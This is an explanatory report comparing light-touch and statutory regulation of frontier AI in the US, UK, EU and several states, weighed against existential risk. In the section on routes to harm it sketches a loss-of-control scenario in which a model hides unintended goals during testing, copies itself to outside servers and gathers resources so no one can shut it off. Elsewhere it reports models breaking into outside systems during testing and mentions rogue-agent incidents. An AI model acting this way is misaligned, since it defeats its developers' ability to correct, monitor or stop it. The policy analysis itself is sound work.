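# Light-touch or statutory regulation of frontier AI: the arguments, judged by existential risk

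## What do light-touch regulation, statutory regulation and existential risk mean?

Regulation of frontier AI covers the laws, public promises and technical standards that constrain how companies build and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some governments take a light-touch approach, relying mainly on commitments by the companies and on laws that predate the technology. Others have written, or are considering, statutory regulation, which places binding duties on AI developers, with penalties for breach.

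The stakes of the disagreement are unusually high because some researchers think future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take away people's power over their own affairs. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the present course will probably lead to catastrophe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. Critics reply that the evidence is still too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation.

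### Frontier AI, training compute and recursive self-improvement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it in relative terms, as systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones in existence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had earlier included danger in the definition, describing a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. The paper uses "could" because many safety practices have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. Its definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a drug-discovery program that identified over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look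 for poisons. The paper would leave such tools to more targeted law.

A company cannot easily tell from either definition whether a rule will apply to it, so legislators often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later rounds of training as well as the first, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months of continuous running to reach that threshold. The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it tracks capability imperfectly, since better data and algorithms can produce the same performance with less computation, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed it only as an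 initial way to identify candidate models.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Each model designs and runs the experiments that produce its successor, which is better at the same work. The process could accelerate or stall, depending on whether each gain outweighs the growing difficulty of the next one and on how many chips are free for experiments. It would happen inside a company before any release, so a rule that applies only at release would not cover it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) reports that Meta's safety policy already names autonomous AI research among the capabilities that could enable a loss of control.

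### Light-touch and statutory regulation

Light-touch regulation relies on voluntary commitments, existing law and at most a few disclosure duties, and adds binding rules only after someone has shown harm. Under statutory regulation, legislation sets duties, and a public authority or court enforces them with penalties for breach. A single law can be both, because "light-touch" describes how much a regime demands and "statutory" describes where its force comes from.

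California's SB 53 is a statute with civil penalties, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a draft of it as "a light-touch approach" that prescribed no particular standards for developers' safety plans. The committee was comparing it with SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed and which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. The enacted version keeps the lighter design. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, but they decide what it says about the topics the law lists. An amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

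Whether regulation counts as light-touch also depends on what it is compared with. Barnett and Scher use the term for private development with limited government intervention, which they contrast with a worldwide halt. Compared with a halt, many statutes are light-touch.

Voluntary schemes can bind developers in practice. A large customer or an insurer can write a developer's safety promise into a contract that a court will enforce, and in many countries a company that advertises a promise and breaks it risks a claim for deception. Voluntary practice can also become law. According to the legislative findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. The operative sections require large developers to comply with the frameworks they write.

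### Four features of a rule

The labels "light-touch" and "statutory" overlap, so a rule is better described by whether it is legally binding, whether it applies before or after harm occurs, whether it prescribes methods or outcomes, and who judges compliance.

A rule has legal force if a court or public authority can impose consequences on a developer that breaks it. A statute has legal force, unlike a pledge made at an international summit, but a small penalty or an understaffed regulator can leave the statute weak.

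Liability law works mostly after harm has occurred. Someone suffers a loss and sues, and the prospect of paying damages makes later developers more careful. A duty to test a model before release applies earlier, when the regulator can only predict the harm and may be wrong.

A rule on methods requires the developer to take a specific step, such as running a named test, while a rule on outcomes sets the required result and lets the developer choose how to reach it. Schuett and colleagues study a closely related choice, between specific rules and general principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles for most requirements and moving towards rules as knowledge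 improves.

That recommendation depends heavily on who judges whether a developer complies. A broad principle constrains a developer very little if the developer interprets it for itself, so Schuett and colleagues pair it with close oversight by regulators and third parties. They assume that regulators, who have limited expertise, are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The judge may also be an auditor whom the developer hires and can replace. In independent verification, by contrast, a body outside the developer's control checks the developer's safety claims.

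These features can be combined in many ways. A law that made developers pay for any damage their models cause would be binding, apply after harm occurs, concern outcomes and leave the judgement to courts. SB 53 is also binding, but its duties apply before harm occurs, and it lets developers choose most of their methods and make the first assessment of their own risks.

### A ladder of seven regimes

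Seven regimes, in rough order of how much freedom they take from a developer, cover most of the proposals in the debate.

| Regime | What it demands of a developer | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing law only | Nothing specific to AI; general law on negligence, fraud, product safety and crime applies | Courts and existing regulators, usually after harm |
| 2. Voluntary commitments | Whatever the developer has promised | Mostly the developer, under pressure from customers and the public |
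| 3. Disclosure duties | Publish safety plans, report incidents, make no false statements about either | A public authority, which checks the disclosure more than the safety |
| 4. Independent verification | Open its models and safety claims to outside checks | A body that the developer does not control |
| 5. Licensing or halting power | Obtain approval before training or release, or stop when an authority orders it | A public authority |
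| 6. Limits on capabilities or pace | Keep models below a ceiling, or slow the rate at which they improve | A public authority with the means to measure both |
| 7. Prohibition | Refrain from building the systems in question | A national authority or an international body |

Light-touch regulation covers the first three regimes and statutory regulation can begin at the third, so disclosure laws are called both. Anderljung and colleagues discuss options ranging from self-regulation and voluntary certification, through registration and reporting, to supervision and licensing. They consider self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough.

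Regime 5 includes licensing and halting power. Licensing requires a developer to get an authority's approval before training or releasing a model. Halting power is the legal authority to suspend a model's development, internal use or release, and it requires the authority to act first. Barnett and Scher propose a broader "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for the whole world to stop frontier development on demand. The world could have an Off Switch and never use it. Using it would bring about their "Halt", a global moratorium until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed safely. A Halt counts as prohibition even though it might end.

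The order is only approximate. A government can combine several regimes, a developer can submit to independent verification without any law requiring it, and a prohibition that nobody enforces may restrain developers less than a strict audit. A regime higher in the order also does not guarantee lower risk, since a rule can push development to places where it does not apply.

### Existential risk and catastrophic risk

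An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The standard account, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord uses a shorter definition, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis, *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Bostrom's word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe runs down, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

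Bostrom uses a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why such a loss differs from other disasters. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, and Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 lives are at stake on Earth alone. His figure assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, and many philosophers reject one of these assumptions. Someone who gives future generations little weight can still consider the death of everyone now alive a supreme loss.

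An existential catastrophe can happen without anyone dying. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists permanent stagnation, the later ruin of good prospects, and what he calls flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a bad form that cannot be fixed. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) similarly groups unrecoverable dystopia with extinction and unrecoverable collapse, because each locks in a bad future.

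Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) gives death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as examples of a "terminal" outcome for an individual. The prisoner survives but loses the life he hoped to lead. Permanent disempowerment would do the same to humanity. People might be fed and healthy while AI systems that they could neither correct nor remove took every important decision. To count as an existential catastrophe, the loss has to be permanent. A dictatorship that falls after fifty years is a calamity, but a society can recover from it, and the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse of civilisation only if it is global and irreversible. The loss also has to be drastic, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a comfortable dependence on machines is drastic enough, depending on how much they value governing themselves.

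US federal law, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, uses "existential risk" only for outcomes that would result in human extinction, which excludes permanent disempowerment with no deaths. A separate federal term, "global catastrophic risk", includes less severe outcomes, covering events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

The threshold for "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is far below existential risk. In AGORA's text, it is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of several specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Extinction would kill roughly 160 million times as many people. The low figure has a good practical reason: a model that can help with a biological weapon meets the definition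 whether the weapon would kill a hundred people or a billion. But requiring a single incident excludes some existential risks. A slow transfer of decisions from people to machines might involve no incident, injuries or property damage, and it would then never meet the definition, however far it went.

### Three routes to existential harm

The most familiar route is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to do great damage, for example by having a model guide a non-expert through designing and producing a new pathogen. The model may otherwise work exactly as its developer intended. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian lock-in and war between great powers as dangers separate from misuse, though a regime that used AI to make its own rule permanent would also be misusing it.

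Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that shape important outcomes. It could happen suddenly. Suppose a developer gives a highly capable model wide access to the developer's computers for research, and the model has goals the developer did not intend. The model hides these goals during testing, copies itself to outside servers, and gains enough money and infrastructure that no one can switch it off. Unlike misuse, this does not require a malicious person, and it could begin before the model is released.

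The third route is the gradual displacement of people from decisions. Firms, courts and ministries might each hand work to AI systems because the systems are quicker and cheaper, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase Chin and colleagues quote from earlier work on gradual disempowerment. This could happen without any system rebelling. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This definition also covers many small, reversible losses that have already happened, so a loss of control is an existential risk only if it is both permanent and drastic. Each step could be lawful and sensible for whoever takes it, which makes it hard to say which developer, if any, a regulator should hold responsible.

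## What does a light-touch approach to frontier AI consist of?

The light-touch approach in the United States and the United Kingdom consists mainly of safety rules that companies write for themselves, government tests that companies agree to, and general law. Neither country has a national statute written for frontier AI. But the US approach is stricter in practice than its formal rules suggest, because the government has forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to delay a public release.

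### Company safety frameworks

A company safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will look for in its models, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks rely on thresholds. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that can guide a non-expert through making a pathogen until it has built strong filters on biology questions and protected the model against theft. It then tests each new model, and if one crosses the threshold, the developer must add the safeguards, restrict the release or stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

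Where no statute sets a safety standard, these frameworks serve as the rules. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the document. This lets a company act much faster than a legislature. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in late November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait is meant to help prevent recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January.

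No US or UK law required any of this. The rules apply to one company, which can drop them at any time, and its competitors don't have to follow them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in the same announcement for mandatory testing and for risk assessments that cover models used inside the laboratories.

### The US policy against new rules

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Department of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and refer them to a new AI Litigation Task Force. The Department of Justice set up the task force in January 2026, but an analysis in the National Law Review from about May found that Commerce's evaluation was still incomplete. The order places no requirements on AI developers and does not itself displace any state law. Displacing one would take an act of Congress or a successful court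 challenge, so companies still had to comply with the state laws that the administration opposed.

The National AI Policy Framework of March 2026 is a four-page set of recommendations for legislation. It too imposes no obligations and preempts nothing, according to the National Law Review analysis. In it, the administration asked for uniform national rules, enforcement by existing agencies instead of a new AI regulator, and a focus on demonstrable harms. The focus on demonstrable harms is the core of the light-touch position.

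### Voluntary testing before release

The administration's position on frontier models shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Officials considered compulsory government review, and an early draft order would have required it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. The order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut the period to 30 days.

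This is Executive Order 14409, and its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
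3. The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get early access.

The order requires agencies to design this process, but no developer has to use it. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only how agencies can interpret that section, and section 5 preserves whatever authority they already have under other laws.

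The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identified several possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow in that the test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help make a biological weapon might never qualify. Outsiders cannot check how the agencies have handled these problems, because the framework, reportedly finished in early August, was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted on that date that even the range of models it covers was unclear.

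Separate agreements between AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Department of Commerce, cover some biological and chemical risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (The Decoder). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI has no power to restrict a model, whatever the results.

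Its resources are also limited. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

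### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside computer systems during testing, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal quotes in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

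- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop them hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

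The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has no legal force. It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS in *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

The Accord also leaves the content of the controls to the companies. It sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, as Business Standard observes in *US AI accord*. The auditor provides an outside check on whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, and the auditor has no standard for judging whether the controls are good enough. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed.

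Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. They are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December members of the Force met the signatories to set dates. The result was a 31 December deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer.

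The White House's wording is softer. In the statement that CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and form an internal team by that date. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The statement mentions no penalty for missing these deadlines.

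The Force may eventually ask for more. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that it was considering how the government could verify safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He pointed to existing law on product liability and corporate responsibility for accountability. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reported that on 10 October the Force had told companies to report rogue-agent incidents immediately or face consequences. If that is right, the demand went beyond the Accord, and no federal statute written for frontier AI supported it.

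### What happens if a company refuses?

Formally, a company faces no penalty for refusing to join the Accord or to submit a model for testing. But Anthropic's experience in June suggests that refusing to cooperate with the government can still do a company serious harm.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform restricted cybersecurity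 tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things.

A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to the letter lifting the controls, the company had agreed in return to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations.

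The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, names a 2018 export control statute as the most likely basis. The statute lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one as broad as this.

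Export controls are a poor substitute for a general power to halt a model. The June order covered access by foreigners, so a developer able to check users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Its American staff could also have kept using the model to build the next one, so such an order can greatly disrupt a business and still do little about recursive self-improvement.

The government has other ways to apply pressure. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in early July. Competitors could see both episodes when deciding how to answer the government's next request.

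### Does the government already approve models before release?

Hashim and colleagues claimed on 4 December that the Trump administration's practice already amounts to approval before release. They described a Senate bill that would require a licence for each advanced model as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). On 8 July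 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI had the administration's "green light" for a broad launch.

Observers with different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, objects that the president took control of releases in secret and without authority from Congress. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation predicted when Trump signed the June order that its voluntary programme would be compulsory in practice, and concluded three weeks later that the prediction had been right (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

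In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

Transformer's claim fits GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI had planned an open launch, held it back when the government asked, and went ahead once the government agreed. The claim fits Fable 5 less well, because the model was already public when Commerce acted, which was closer to using a power to halt than to licensing. No known rule requires every developer to wait for approval, and the interventions affected who could use a finished model, not training or internal use.

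The evidence from the autumn is weaker, partly because the framework was still secret in October. Crowell & Moring read the Accord as a move towards a lighter approach. The administration can probably delay most releases, but that falls short of a licensing system in which every model must meet a known standard.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave existing regulators five broad principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Each regulator was to apply them within its own field. The government planned no new AI regulator and, initially, no new statutory duties. This approach works reasonably well for a medical device or a credit-scoring tool, which already has a regulator, but it leaves a gap for a general-purpose model, whose development falls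 within no single regulator's field.

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new Labour government repeated the aim that July when it announced its plans for Parliament. By October 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

Meanwhile the government relies on the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests frontier models before and after release, but only because developers agree to give it access. It cannot require access to a model or block its release. It has far more money than its US counterpart and, according to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, over a hundred technical experts.

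At Labour's 2026 party conference, Narayan said that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. His reasons, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, were that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

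John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may lawfully train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Such civil claims are largely untested. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing said the UK courts had come closest to ruling on one in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK.

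The lawyers are right that copyright law and the shortage of data centres do not amount to a ban on training models in Britain. Copyright law makes training expensive, but a company with enough money can pay for licences, and new investment could ease the shortage. Neither obstacle depends on how dangerous a model is, and neither stops people in Britain from using a model trained abroad.

Narayan acknowledged part of this problem on 12 October, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said that capable models that anyone can download "make it impossible to be an isolated island". He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which left more room for a new law than his conference remarks had. But he stressed expertise at least as much, recalling that Britain's early laws against child labour achieved little until 1833, when the government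 appointed inspectors who could enforce them. The comparison supports giving the AI Security Institute more staff, but the institute, unlike the factory inspectors, has no statute to enforce.

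## What do existing laws require, and what would the pending bills add?

The laws enacted so far mostly require large developers to write safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Only the European Union's law lets an authority take a frontier model off the market, and none of the laws clearly lets an official stop a training run. Several bills in the US Congress would add government testing and a power to halt models, but none had become law by early December 2026.

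### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do damage across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in American state laws. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable.

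The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a voluntary code of practice, not in the Act, and a developer that declines to sign the code must show that it complies in some other way.

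Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require new safeguards or have the model withdrawn from sale. But this power concerns the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale, so it is uncertain how far the duties apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

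### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed closely related laws. All three use the thresholds in California's SB 53, which are 10^26 operations for coverage and $500 million in annual revenue for the fullest duties. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so they cover practically every major developer in the world.

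California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The state can therefore learn about some dangers before a release, although the developers make the assessments themselves. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the law protects employee whistleblowers.

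New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, *United States*). It imposes much the same duties but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting an incident. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these laws to require outside audits. From January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other.

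None of the three states gives an official the power to halt a dangerous model. Each state's attorney general can seek civil penalties when a developer breaks the law, but a developer can comply by filing its reports on time and following a weak framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would turn most of the state duties into federal ones and add outside checks that grow with the size of the developer:

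- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an annual auditor.
- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce.

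The annual auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The verification organisation judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The White House Accord gives auditors no standard for making that judgement. Under FRONTIER's standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This cost-benefit test sets no maximum risk. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction and will save 100,000 lives through medical research. Counting only people alive today, the expected death toll is about 80,000, so the model would pass. If the verifier also counted future generations, expected deaths would far exceed the lives saved and the model would fail. The definition doesn't specify whether to count them.

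The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington.

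The bill would bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. It would therefore probably have ruled out improvised measures like the June order against Anthropic's models, at least where the government's reason was the same kind of danger.

Trahan has since revised the bill to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress.

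### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Hashim and colleagues judge the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

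The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI, the testing centre in the Department of Commerce, require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs it uses. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, this one addresses recursive self-improvement most directly.

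The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Developers release a new generation of models every few months, so several generations would come out before the standards took effect.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026). It would license advanced models before release. Independent verification organisations would do the testing that SAFE assigns to the government.

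The American AI Security Act, a narrower bipartisan bill, would have the National Security Agency review models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model. But a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let models through by default if the agency lacked the staff to finish its reviews on time.

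### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill, which would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

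Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The argument is persuasive on the power to halt a release, since FRONTIER would let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Involving a judge, as Anthropic's draft would, offers more protection against political abuse, which is a reasonable concern given the secrecy of the June order, but it would slow the response to an emergency.

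Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November, Dario Amodei published a stricter outline. Its proposals, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, include government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

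### The British committee's proposal

In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

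The committee wants a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, though the government does not have to accept any part of the plan. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Separating the jobs would let the institute keep working closely with companies without having to punish them.

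### The regimes compared

A dash in the table means that the accounts cited above give no figure or date.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Who can halt a model, and on what test | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | European Commission | Commission can withdraw a model from the market on a serious, substantiated concern about systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
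| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents and internal risks | Mainly the developer | No one | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California, with faster incident reports | Mainly the developer | No one | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
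| Illinois SB 315 | As California | Similar, plus annual audits | Independent auditor | No one | Civil penalties | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
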